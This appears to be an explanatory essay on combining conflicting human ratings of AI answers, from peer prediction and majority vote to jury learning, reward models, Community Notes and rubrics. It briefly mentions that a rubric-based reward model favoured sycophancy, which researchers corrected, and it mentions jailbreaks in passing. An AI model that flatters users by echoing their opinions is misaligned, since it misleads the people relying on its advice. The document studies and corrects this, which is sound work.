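Peer prediction detects information that raters share, whether or not it has anything to do with harm. If half the answers in a batch are long, Ana and Ben can call the short ones harmful and the long ones harmless without reading any. They then always agree on the same item and agree half the time on unrelated ones, so each scores 0.5, more than eight times what they earned by reading carefully. Gao and colleagues proved that if raters can all see some cue that takes little effort to spot, no scheme that relies only on their reports, without advance knowledge of how their judgments are related, can guarantee that honest work earns the most.

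Gao and colleagues recommend comparing a random sample of labels with a trusted evaluator's and paying a fixed amount for the rest. This needs fewer checks than combining the trusted evaluator with peer prediction, and it works well where trusted evaluators exist, as in grading student essays. For the smacking answer, however, the trusted evaluator's label becomes the answer key, and raters who honestly disagree with it are again penalized. A team could instead use Zhang, Pang and colleagues' method of comparing only answers of similar length, but that removes only the cues the team has thought of.

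Raters who hold a minority view can score badly even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose half the answers in a batch recommend a light smack and half give ordinary bedtime advice. Eighty per cent of raters call the smacking answers harmful, and the other 20 per cent call nothing harmful. The lenient raters therefore score zero, the same as someone who clicks "harmless" without reading, while the others average 0.4.

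The problem gets worse if the groups hold opposite views. If the bedtime advice is replaced with answers telling a boy that nobody loves him, and 80 per cent of raters condemn only those answers while 20 per cent condemn only the smack, the majority average 0.3 and the minority −0.3. A thoughtful dissenter then looks like a saboteur. Pairing raters with people who share their outlook would fix this, but the team would have to know the groups beforehand. *NUTMEG* (2025) offers a statistical method for separating such group differences from spam. In simulations, its accuracy on the minority's labels fell by an average of 4.22 per cent as spam rose from none to 25 per cent of labels, and some items had too few minority raters to distinguish real disagreement from spam.

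To check raters who score badly, the team can also add clear questions, half of them plainly harmful, and hidden repeats, which test whether a rater gives the same answer each time.

| Rater | Clear questions | Hidden repeats | Peer-prediction score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always clicks "harmless" | Fails the harmful half | Passes | Zero |
| Clicks at random | Fails | Fails | About zero |
| Reverses every label | Fails, unless they spot the test | Passes | Negative |
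| Copies a chatbot that others also copy | Passes | Mostly passes | High, unless corrected |
| Sincerely disagrees with the majority | Passes | Mostly passes | Zero or negative |

A rater who passes the first two checks but has a low peer-prediction score is probably a dissenter, or else a saboteur who has learned to recognise the clear questions. The team should ask the rater to explain a few labels before cutting their pay.

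## How should conflicting labels be combined?

Majority vote, the usual way to combine several labels into one, makes labels more accurate when each rater is right more often than wrong and the raters make their mistakes independently. The Marquis de Condorcet proved this in 1785 in a theorem about juries. The table shows how often the majority is right when every rater is equally accurate.

| Number of raters | Each is right 60% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time |
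| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In the right-hand column, adding raters only makes the wrong verdict more likely. This can happen when badly written guidelines lead most raters to misread them in the same way. Voting also can't remove a bias that good raters share.

Both conditions assume that there is a right answer. When raters differ in their values, a vote only finds the more common view among the people who happened to rate the item. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that the resulting labels can be inconsistent even if every rater is consistent. Suppose 60 per cent of a large rater pool considers any advice to smack a child harmful, the rest consider it acceptable, and nobody makes mistakes. A random panel of three, deciding by majority vote, will choose "harmful"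 65 per cent of the time. If different panels judge two answers that contain the same sentence advising a light smack, the answers will get opposite labels 46 per cent of the time.

Munir and colleagues conclude that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. That is plausible when such people dominate the pool of raters, but they don't always. Among the InstructGPT raters who reported their nationality, Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans.

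One option is to treat an answer as unsafe if any group objects to it. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in the DICES dataset had rules that marked as unsafe some conversations the majority had called safe. They suggest adding these rules to the majority's. This stops large groups from outvoting small ones, but the false alarms add up. If each of ten groups independently flags 3 per cent of harmless answers, together they flag 26 per cent. Adding rules can also make a system stricter but never more lenient, so it doesn't help a group that finds the majority too strict.

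### Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy

Majority vote counts careful and careless raters equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to weight them without an answer key. They considered cases where several doctors record a patient's history, the records conflict, and nobody knows the true answers.

The method gives each rater a separate error rate for each true class. For harm labels this means two numbers: sensitivity, the share of harmful answers that the rater calls harmful, and specificity, the share of harmless answers that the rater calls harmless. The program alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating these rates:

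1. It starts from the votes. If three of five raters call an answer harmful, the answer's probability of being harmful is 60 per cent.
2. It estimates how common harm is and how accurate each rater is. Suppose the probabilities of harm for all the answers Ana labelled add up to 40, and the answers she called harmful account for 36 of that. Her sensitivity is then 90 per cent.
3. It recalculates each answer's probability, giving more weight to the raters who now look more accurate.
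4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The program takes the prior odds that an answer is harmful and multiplies them by one ratio for each rater who labelled it:

ratio for "harmful" = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

ratio for "harmless" = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Suppose 20 per cent of answers are harmful, so the prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Ana, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent, calls an answer harmful, which multiplies the odds by 9. Ben and Chloe, at 60 per cent on both measures, call it harmless, and each label multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3.

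0.25 × 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 1

Odds of 1 mean a 50 per cent probability that the answer is harmful, whereas a majority vote would have stored "harmless". The result also depends on how common harmful answers are. If half of all answers were harmful, the same three labels would give an 80 per cent probability of harm.

Estimating a rater's accuracy separately for each class lets the program learn from biased raters. Suppose a rater labels 95 per cent of harmful answers "harmful", but also half of the harmless ones. Her "harmful" label multiplies the odds that an answer is harmful by only 1.9, while her "harmless" label cuts them to a tenth. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) shows that a rater who gives the same mix of labels whatever the item has no effect on the estimates. A rater who reverses every label is as informative as an honest one, as long as there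 aren't too many such raters.

Dawid-Skene works well where a true label exists. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of whom were adversarial. With five labels per item, majority vote recovered 87.3 per cent of the true labels and Dawid-Skene 94.4 per cent. Replacing the two adversaries with mediocre raters cut Dawid-Skene's advantage to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. The advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when raters' errors depended on the true class, which majority vote can't correct for.

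### How a coherent minority comes to look careless

Because Dawid-Skene assumes one true label per item, it treats a difference in values as rater error. Suppose ten raters label 1,000 answers about parenting, of which 100 give instructions for a beating, 300 recommend a light smack and 600 are harmless. Seven of the raters consider smacking harmful and three don't. Each rater also mislabels 5 per cent of the answers by accident.

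The program starts from the votes and settles on "harmful" as the true label for the smacking answers. The three lenient raters then seem to miss most of the harm. Each of them calls 95 of the 100 beatings harmful but only 15 of the 300 smacking answers, so their estimated sensitivity is 110 out of 400, or 27.5 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the other seven.

Two lenient raters and one strict rater judge a new answer about smacking, and they vote two to one for "harmless". The prior odds that the answer is harmful are 400/600. The strict rater's vote multiplies these odds by 19, while each lenient rater's vote multiplies them by only 0.725/0.95, or 0.76. The final odds are about 7.4, so the program gives an 88 per cent probability that the answer is harmful. Yet the lenient raters were exactly as careful as everyone else. Under majority vote, they would at least have won when they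 held two of the three places.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also describes GLAD, an extension that estimates how difficult each item is. GLAD could attribute some of the disagreement between raters to a difficult item instead of poor raters, but it still estimates a single true label for each item.

### Keeping the split in the training data

CrowdTruth, which Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty developed in the 2010s, starts from the idea that disagreement can reveal something about the item, the rater or the set of labels. Raters tick every option that applies, and the team gives each option a score instead of choosing a winner:

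score = ticks for this option / √(sum of the squared ticks for every option)

Suppose ten raters judge the smacking answer. Six tick "distress", three tick "physical injury" and one ticks "no harm". The scores are 0.88, 0.44 and 0.15. If all ten had ticked the same label, it would score 1 and the others 0. Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty found that crowd labels scored this way matched the quality of experts' labels on medical sentences, at a lower cost. But medical sentences concern matters of fact, and CrowdTruth also judges raters partly by how closely they match the others, so a minority who agree with each other can again look like poor workers.

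A simpler approach trains a model to predict the split itself. If 60 per cent of raters call an answer harmful, the training target is 0.6 instead of 1. The penalty for predicting a probability p is

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p is 0.6. Researchers call such targets soft labels. They cost more than ordinary ones because the team needs many raters per item to know the split. A free alternative, label smoothing, pretends that every item is slightly uncertain.

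*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) compared soft labels with label smoothing on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Soft labels hardly changed how often the model picked the most popular answer (77.8 per cent, compared with 76.9 for ordinary training), but they raised the correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement from 0.49 to 0.64. No amount of smoothing raised it above 0.49. Heavy smoothing helped on the most contested items but more than doubled the error on clear ones.

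Kohli also found that about ten raters per item gave most of the improvement in predicting the split, but that ranking items by how contested they are required 20 to 50. These numbers come mainly from judgments about logic, so they are only a rough guide for value labels. Sampling error is another reason to use more raters. If 60 per cent of a large pool objects to a light smack, the share who object in a random panel of five has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, compared with 7 points in a panel of 50.

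Few teams can pay 50 people to judge every answer, so it makes sense to find the contested ones first. Homayounirad and colleagues trained models to flag arguments whose underlying values people might reasonably interpret differently. Models trained to detect this directly did significantly better than models that predicted the values and inferred disagreement from the predictions. A team could use such a detector to send the smacking answer to 50 raters and the bedtime advice to three.

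### Predicting each rater and choosing a jury

A developer can see from a distribution of labels how many people object, but not who they are. The model from Davani and her co-authors predicts each rater's label separately, so the developer can decide afterwards how to combine them. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) adds a prediction of which group a text might target, and uses it to estimate how raters from that group would judge the text. Its model was 22 per cent better than one that ignored individuals at predicting both individual ratings and the targeted group's combined rating.

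Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer choose whose predicted labels count. Their data consisted of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The system works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict any rater's score for a new comment from the text, the rater's identity and the groups the rater belongs to.
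2. The developer fills twelve seats by description, for example six women and six men, or four people who are Black and eight who are not.
3. The program draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's score and averages the scores within each jury.
4. The median of these averages is the verdict. A comment counts as toxic if its verdict is above 1.

Suppose the model predicts that foster carers would give the smacking answer an average of 1.8 for harm, and other parents 0.6. A jury of three foster carers and nine other parents averages 0.9, so the answer passes. With five foster carers and seven other parents, the average is 1.1 and the answer fails. The program can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, which shows the developer how much the verdict depends on the jury's makeup. The jury can also vary by topic, so that more women judge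 comments about women.

Jury learning's predictions missed individual ratings by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same score for everyone. A version that was given raters' groups but not their identities missed by 0.81, so group membership accounted for only about a third of the improvement. The standard classifier was also much less accurate for some groups than others. Its average error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, and jury learning reduced these to 0.65 and 0.62.

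Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and analysed the choices of 16. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times as much representation as the dataset did, and non-binary jurors 31.5 times as much. The juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 14 per cent of comments. Munir and colleagues cite this figure as the effect of changing the jury, but some of the difference may come from changing the model, because Gordon and colleagues did not compare the verdicts with those of the same system using a jury that mirrored the dataset.

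An average error of 0.61 is also large when the line between toxic and acceptable is at 1. Averaging over a jury of ten reduces the error to 0.27, but averaging only helps if the errors differ from juror to juror. If the model misjudges what foster carers think, adding more simulated foster carers makes the verdict worse, and no real foster carer is there to object. The developer also decides who is on the jury, and the method makes that choice visible but doesn't ensure that it's fair.

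### How well can models predict disagreement?

The 2025 Learning With Disagreements contest had two tasks, predicting the split of labels on an item and predicting each rater's own label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 15 teams on four datasets covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and logical inference. The three best systems on the first task all predicted individual raters' labels and then added up the predictions.

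Individual raters' labels were much harder to predict on some datasets than on others. On a six-point sarcasm scale, the winning system's average error was 16 per cent of the scale's range, compared with 24 per cent for always guessing the most frequent label. On irony, where 506 people had labelled exchanges in nine languages, the winning system got 28.9 per cent of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6 per cent for the same baseline, and no other team did significantly better than this baseline. Gains were much larger on the paraphrase and inference data, but they are less relevant here because only four people had labelled the data and the best systems could use the labellers' written explanations.

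The winning team found that examples of a rater's past labels greatly improved its predictions, while age, gender and other demographic details made hardly any difference. Some teams with smaller models benefited from such details, especially nationality and ethnicity. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the contest doesn't show how well these methods work for new raters. None of the four tasks involved judging harm.

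Language models that haven't learned from particular raters can produce labels that no rater chose. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, call these "ghost predictions". They tested four small open models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on four datasets about hate speech, violence, offensiveness and unacceptable comments. The models were generally less certain where people disagreed, but on the violence data this link was weak among ghost predictions. The larger models were more confident than the smaller ones in their ghost predictions, so a developer can't rely on a model's confidence to tell whether any rater agrees with it.

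A ghost prediction isn't necessarily wrong. Ghosts were rarest in the dataset with about 32 raters per item, where raters together used 92 per cent of the available scores. In the violence data, with about six raters per item, they used only 35 per cent, so some ghosts may be labels that another rater would have chosen.

Lai and colleagues also report that the models consistently resemble men under 30 from sub-Saharan Africa least, and suggest that the pretraining text is the cause. The evidence for this pattern is weak. About 22 per cent of the 169 men were among the quarter of raters closest to the models, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance, and that gap is within ordinary sampling error. Repeating the comparison with other models adds little evidence, because the 169 men were the same each time.

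### Reward models that predict a spread

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one number, so an answer that everyone finds tolerable can score the same as one that some people love and others hate. A distributional reward model predicts how much the scores would vary as well. In a simple version, people's scores for an answer follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((mA − mB) / √(sA² + sB²))

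where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Training adjusts both m and s to fit the raters' choices.

Suppose 70 per cent of people would score the smacking answer 1 and the other 30 per cent would score it −2, while everyone would score the answer without the smack 0. The smacking answer has the higher average, 0.1, and would win 70 per cent of comparisons, so ordinary training favours it. But its scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4. A developer who subtracts the standard deviation from the mean gets −1.3 for the smacking answer and 0 for the other, which reverses the order. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains for the worst-served group instead of the average. It would also choose the answer without the smack, because 0 is better than −2.

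In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed a method for predicting such distributions and found that it made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some raters in their data had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, so a wide distribution suggested that an answer pleased only one group.

A model can learn the spread reliably only if it has several labels per comparison or a record of who gave each one, and developers often publish neither. Xu, Santosh and Plank give the example of HelpSteer2, a public dataset that at first contained only the average of five raters' scores and now includes the individual ones. They also cite a 2025 study by Michael Zhang and colleagues, who found that training on combined labels rewards a model for taking a decisive stance as much on contested questions as on questions where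 people agree.

### Community Notes

The methods so far count labels, weight them or predict them. Community Notes, the system with which X adds context to misleading posts, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Contributors write the notes and rate each other's as helpful or unhelpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe how it worked while X was still Twitter and the feature was called Birdwatch. The program predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

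rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(u) is the user's leniency. The viewpoints of the user and the note are f(u) and f(n), each a single number that may be positive or negative. The note's general helpfulness, i(n), is what remains after accounting for leniency and viewpoint. The program works out all these numbers from the ratings, without any information about anyone's politics, and it published a note if i(n) was at least 0.40.

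The table compares two invented notes, each with 100 ratings. Left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. The example sets μ to 0.3 and assumes that no rater is unusually lenient.

| | Note A | Note B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 90 of 90 | 40 of 50 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
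| Helpful ratings overall | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint, f(n) | −0.5 | 0 |
| General helpfulness, i(n) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Published | No | Yes |

Twitter's earlier rule published any note with at least 84 per cent helpful ratings, so it would have chosen note A and rejected note B. (In the real system, a penalty on large values pulls all the numbers towards zero. The penalty on i(n) is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoints, so the program attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever it can.)

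Wojcik and colleagues tested both rules in a survey of Twitter users. People who saw a note chosen by the new method were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84 per cent rule, the figure was 22 per cent. Republicans rated the new method's notes about 10 points more helpful than those from simpler rules, and Democrats about 3 points. The researchers had used this survey to pick the best of several algorithms, which tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a later survey the effect was 26 per cent, though that survey used a lower threshold for including notes.

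The system has several known weaknesses:

- It misses good notes. Wojcik and colleagues preferred this to publishing bad ones, and a correct note that one side refuses to accept may never appear.
- It needs a lot of ratings. In the early data, half of the notes had four or fewer.
- It filters raters by agreement. Before the final calculation, the program dropped anyone whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66 per cent of the time. Together with other filters, this removed about half of the raters.
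- It represents viewpoint with a single number. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still does this to avoid overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the data. People who agree about politics but disagree about religion or children can then look as if they were on the same side.
- Groups can try to manipulate it. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) studies coordinated attacks on the core algorithm, and lists defences that X has added, such as detecting groups of accounts that rate together and waiting for more ratings before settling a note's status.

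For harm labels, the default when opposing sides disagree matters more than any of these. If Community Notes finds no agreement, a post goes without a note. If a team labelled answers as harmful only when opposing sides agreed, it would catch instructions for a beating but miss advice to give a light smack, because defenders of smacking would never call that harmful. The answer would stay in use, so the lenient side would get its way even without a majority. The method is better suited to choosing criteria or answers that both sides can accept.

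### Is disagreement worth preserving for its own sake?

"Human label variation" is disagreement that reflects legitimate differences rather than mistakes. Xu, Santosh and Plank write that researchers first treated it as noise to remove, and later as a signal that could improve models. They argue that preserving it should be an end in itself (a "Selbstzweck"), because it embodies the plurality of human values. In their view, datasets with one label per comparison create a false consensus. They cite Zhang's finding that annotators disagreed on more than 30 per cent of comparisons in two preference datasets, and that fewer than a quarter of those disagreements looked like pure error.

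One objection is that a chatbot has to give the parent an answer about smacking even when raters are split 60 to 40. Xu and her co-authors accept that a single decision is sometimes necessary, and point to courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions. A dataset could likewise store "harmful" together with the two dissenting labels and their reasons, which a later team could use if the company changed its policy.

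Contrary to the objection, the split can also help the company make the decision. Suppose the company considers it five times as bad to give a person advice they find harmful as to withhold advice they find acceptable. If a share p of people object to the smack, the company should leave it out when 5p > 1 − p, that is, when more than one person in six objects. The company can't apply this rule with only a majority label, because 10 per cent and 40 per cent opposition would both be labelled "acceptable".

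Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) add in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that two people who disagree about two answers may both be happy with a third. If one rater wants an answer that doesn't discriminate and another wants a short one, a short answer that doesn't discriminate suits both. Raters who accept the smacking answer may likewise accept one that leaves out the smack, since they may find the smack acceptable without thinking it necessary.

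Personalisation, which gives each user the answer they prefer, is a less satisfactory way to handle conflicting labels. Fleisig and colleagues warn that it can support misinformation a user already believes, and that developers must still decide when to use it. If a chatbot recommends smacking only to parents who approve of it, the parents may all be content, but their children have no say in what it recommends.

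The other main objection is that some variation is noise. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) examined a sample of posts on which raters had disagreed. In the dataset on sexism, an expert judged 76 per cent of the disagreements valid, which leaves about a quarter as probable error. That is only one expert's opinion, but the share is close to the one in Zhang's study. Some raters also have no preference to preserve. Xu and her co-authors agree that errors should be removed, but concede that they are still hard to separate from real differences, even when raters explain their labels.

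Fleisig and colleagues recommend filtering raters by whether their own labels are consistent, not by whether they agree with other raters. They also want developers to state in advance which disagreements they will accept. For example, a picture of a painted bird can be labeled "bird" or "painting" but not "cat". With values, which disagreements are acceptable depends on what the labels are for. A researcher studying prejudice has good reason to keep a racist rater's sincere labels, even though a hate speech filter shouldn't learn from them.

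There is therefore a stronger case for keeping individual labels than for valuing all variation in itself. Most of the benefits that Xu and her co-authors describe, such as more representative models and research into why people disagree, would justify keeping the labels even if variation had no value in itself. Storing the labels costs little once a team has paid for them, and it lets the team still apply any of the methods above. If the team keeps only the majority's verdict, it can't recover the other labels and would have to pay raters to judge the answers again.

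## Can better task design and discussion settle what a label means?

Voting, weighting and prediction all start from finished labels. A team can also change how raters reach their labels, for example by letting them argue, giving them past decisions to follow, or splitting one broad question into many narrow ones. Which of these helps depends on why the raters disagree. Raters can correct a careless mistake by looking again, and the team can fill a gap in the guidelines. But if raters disagree about whether parents may smack their children, a better task can only reveal that disagreement.

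### Letting raters argue

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) lets raters exchange arguments without being online at the same time. A rater first answers a question, then writes a reason for the answer if nobody has yet defended it. If somebody has already defended the opposite answer, the rater reads that argument and may switch.

Drapeau and colleagues asked raters to decide whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. The rules were tricky, since holding national office in a country counted as living there but working in a place did not. Fifty-one people who only gave answers were right 59 per cent of the time. Another 116, who also wrote reasons and read opposing arguments, were right 71 per cent of the time. Their first answers, before they saw any opposing argument, were right 66 per cent of the time. Having to give a reason may make people think harder,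 though the researchers couldn't rule out that weaker raters had dropped out. The best version of the system, which kept only raters who wrote relatively complex reasons, reached 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 per cent for majority voting without arguments and 64 per cent for weighting raters by their estimated accuracy.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) put pairs of raters who disagreed into a live chat. On similar sentences, this raised the average rater's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for a copy of MicroTalk. On a word puzzle with about seven to ten possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent. Of the changes raters made to their answers about the sentences, 79 per cent came from being convinced by an argument and 18 per cent from learning a rule.

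The choice of sentences may have exaggerated these gains. The right answer was "yes" for all 20 of MicroTalk's sentences, and Cicero used the same 20 plus three more. Anything that made raters more likely to say yes would have looked like better judgment. The word puzzle doesn't have this problem, but only 12 people took part.

### Which disputes discussion settles

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues compared the sentence task with a more subjective one, deciding whether a product review was sarcastic. They formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of written discussion, each rater privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". A dispute counted as resolved if everyone remaining in the group chose the same label.

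Raters also said why they thought they had disagreed. Disputes were less likely to be resolved when raters said that the case was a matter of taste, the definition was vague, or the text contained conflicting evidence. Suppose a group has a 70 per cent chance of settling a dispute when no member gives any of these reasons. Under the researchers' statistical model, that chance falls to about 21 per cent if all the members call the case a matter of taste, and to about 35 per cent if they all blame the definition. But the raters gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case a matter of taste because they had failed to agree.

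With these reasons included in the model, disputes about sarcasm were no less likely to be resolved than disputes about where someone had lived. Groups can evidently settle a question that has no firm definition, so their agreement doesn't prove that it had a right answer.

Discussion improved the labels for the sentences, where the researchers could check them. Raters who reconsidered alone did no better than before, and neither did raters who saw the others' votes but couldn't talk to them.

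### Persuasion or conformity?

When a question has a known answer, a team can tell whether raters were right to change their minds. But a lenient rater who switches to "harmful" after discussing the smacking answer may have missed the smack the first time, learned how the team defines injury, been convinced that smacking is wrong, or given in because two people disagreed with her.

Schaekermann and colleagues looked for such conformity in groups that began two against one. These groups were about as likely to end with the majority's label as not to, and the researchers concluded that their method discourages groupthink. Their test is too weak to support that conclusion because it counts unresolved disputes as evidence against groupthink. Suppose that out of 100 groups, 50 adopt the majority's label, 45 stay divided and five adopt the dissenter's. The test would show no groupthink, although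 the majority won 50 of the 55 disputes that ended in agreement. The study also offered raters a 50-cent bonus if everyone in the group chose the expert's answer, which gave them a reason to agree.

Even when raters are really persuaded, their answers don't always improve. In one MicroTalk experiment, raters changed their answers 46 per cent of the time after reading arguments written by the researchers, and 20 per cent of the time after reading other raters' arguments. The researchers' arguments were better written and persuaded more people, but the changes were no more likely to be towards the right answer. With a value label, the team couldn't have checked whether the changes were towards the right answer.

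A team can still test for conformity by showing some raters only the votes and others both the votes and the arguments. If just as many people switch in both groups, the arguments probably aren't the cause. The team can also ask raters privately, a week later, about a new answer that gives the same advice. Raters who were convinced should keep their new view, while those who only gave in may return to their old one. The team should also keep the labels from before the discussion, because the raters are no longer independent afterwards, and agreement among three people who have persuaded each other is poor evidence of how many parents accept smacking.

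### Turning conflicts into categories

Discussion asks raters to settle the boundary of a label themselves. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, instead use their conflicts to show the project owner where the boundary is unclear. The process has three steps:

1. Raters vote on each item without detailed guidelines. Items on which they agree get that label.
2. For the other items, raters explain their votes.
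3. Raters read one another's explanations and sort the disputed items into named categories. The project owner later decides how to label each category.

Suppose raters disagree about 300 of 1,000 parenting answers and sort those 300 into "light smack", "locked in a room" and "threatens to withdraw love". The owner then makes three decisions instead of 300. If the company later changes its mind about smacking, it can relabel the whole category without hiring anyone. Structured labelling lets a single person put off decisions in a similar way, but here the raters find the difficult categories and somebody else decides how to label them.

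Chang and colleagues compared Revolt with ordinary crowd labelling and found that Revolt produced high-quality labels without written guidelines but cost more. A version in which raters worked together was more accurate and cheaper than one in which they worked separately.

Revolt works well when guidelines are vague, because it finds gaps that the guideline writers didn't foresee. When the raters' values differ, the owner decides, and that one decision applies to every answer in the category. The owner could put the three categories to a panel of parents, or to the simulated panels of jury learning, but the method doesn't require it.

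### Deciding by precedent

Communities often have habits that their written rules don't describe. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, try to capture these habits by having raters follow past decisions, much as judges follow earlier cases. Software finds the 15 past cases most similar to the new one. The rater marks each as a precedent or not applicable, and the decision follows from the chosen precedents.

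They tested this with 35 members of three Reddit communities, who decided whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 online workers, who rated the toxicity of posts. Other raters in the study worked from written rules. In four of the five groups tested, precedents brought decisions 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points closer to the group's recorded decisions. When a language model replaced the raters, the gains in those four groups were 20.8 to 32.9 points.

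These gains appeared only when the precedents were binding. Chen and Zhang also asked raters for their own verdict after they had read the past cases, and in those four groups these verdicts were not significantly better than those based on rules. In the fifth group, from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the raters' own verdicts improved by 20 points, while binding precedents made no significant difference. Chen and Zhang suggest that this forum tolerates more ambiguity than the others.

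The figures measure consistency with earlier decisions, which isn't the same as agreement between raters or fairness. If moderators used to remove harmless posts by one group, following precedent will make new raters remove such posts more reliably. Precedents also slow change, since a rater whose views on smacking have shifted must still follow the old cases. Someone also has to decide the first smacking case, so the method settles a difference in values only by favouring whoever judged first.

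### Many small questions

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health advice, replaces one overall score with a rubric. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop the test, which has 5,000 conversations with criteria written by physicians.

Narrow questions help prevent careless mistakes, because a rater who has to look for physical punishment is less likely to overlook a smack. They also help when guidelines are vague, provided the criteria themselves are clear. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study scored eight separate qualities and still hardly agreed, partly because they applied different standards to one of the qualities.

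To get a single score, the team multiplies each criterion's score by a weight and adds up the results:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Suppose raters agree on which criteria apply to each of the two versions of the discipline answer, scoring 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two companies then weight the criteria differently.

| Criterion | With the smack | Without the smack | Company A's weight | Company B's weight |
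| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the parent to explain the rule | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Says what to try if the first steps fail | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Suggests hitting the child | 1 | 0 | −2 | −8 |

The smacking answer wins by 3 points to 2 at company A and loses by −3 to 2 at company B. The raters agree 100 per cent of the time, but only because their moral disagreement is now in the last two columns, where they have no say. Leaving a criterion off the list has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. For example, if nobody thinks to ask whether the boy's brother is safe, no answer can earn points for it.

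Adding up points also lets strengths make up for serious faults. A chatbot could get enough points for clarity and politeness to offset a failure to recognise an emergency. On HealthBench, the best models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case scores were a third lower than their averages, and they remained unreliable in emergencies. A team can prevent such trade-offs by making some criteria compulsory, though choosing which ones is another value judgment.

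### Rubrics against biased labels

Rubrics can also limit which biases a reward model picks up from its labels. In *From Constitutions to Control* (September 2026), Gaebler, Isley and colleagues do this by making the reward a weighted sum of scores on named criteria. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, into 329 criteria, and used 89 of them in their experiments. AI judges scored candidate answers on each criterion and ranked the answers overall, and a program found the weights that best predicted the rankings.

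The researchers could then read the weights and correct them. They found that the fitted reward favoured sycophancy, so they penalised it, and the models they trained became much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics left out of the training. To measure sycophancy, the judge compared an answer with answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion. This comparison would reveal, for example, a chatbot that recommends smacking only to parents who say they approve of it.

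In another experiment, they trained reward models on preference labels with a gender bias. Ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while models restricted to the criteria reproduced much less of it. A bias can still get through if it overlaps with one of the criteria. For instance, labels from raters who approve of smacking might raise the weight on respecting parents' choices. But a developer can at least see that weight and question it.

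The experiments relied on AI judges throughout. The same model scored the criteria, ranked the answers and was then trained, so a misreading of a criterion could affect every stage. Gaebler and colleagues also moved the models' answers to the right by changing the weights to reward conservative arguments more and liberal ones less. A company could adjust the weights in the same way to remove a political tilt or add one. The researchers say that their framework doesn't determine which priorities a model should have.

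### A second look

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them missed a detail, and pointing it out needn't involve telling anyone what to think. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this with privacy judgments in *PrivacyAlign*. Raters read about an AI assistant acting for a user, for example by sending a message, and compared two versions of what it might send. They marked whether each version leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant, chose the better one and wrote down their reasons.

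Raters gave their own labels and reasons before seeing an AI-written comparison, which listed the information in each version and what appeared in only one. It included no judgment about whether any of the information was private or relevant. Raters could then revise their labels and reasons. This order kept the AI from influencing their initial judgment, and a team that stores both the initial and revised labels can see what changed.

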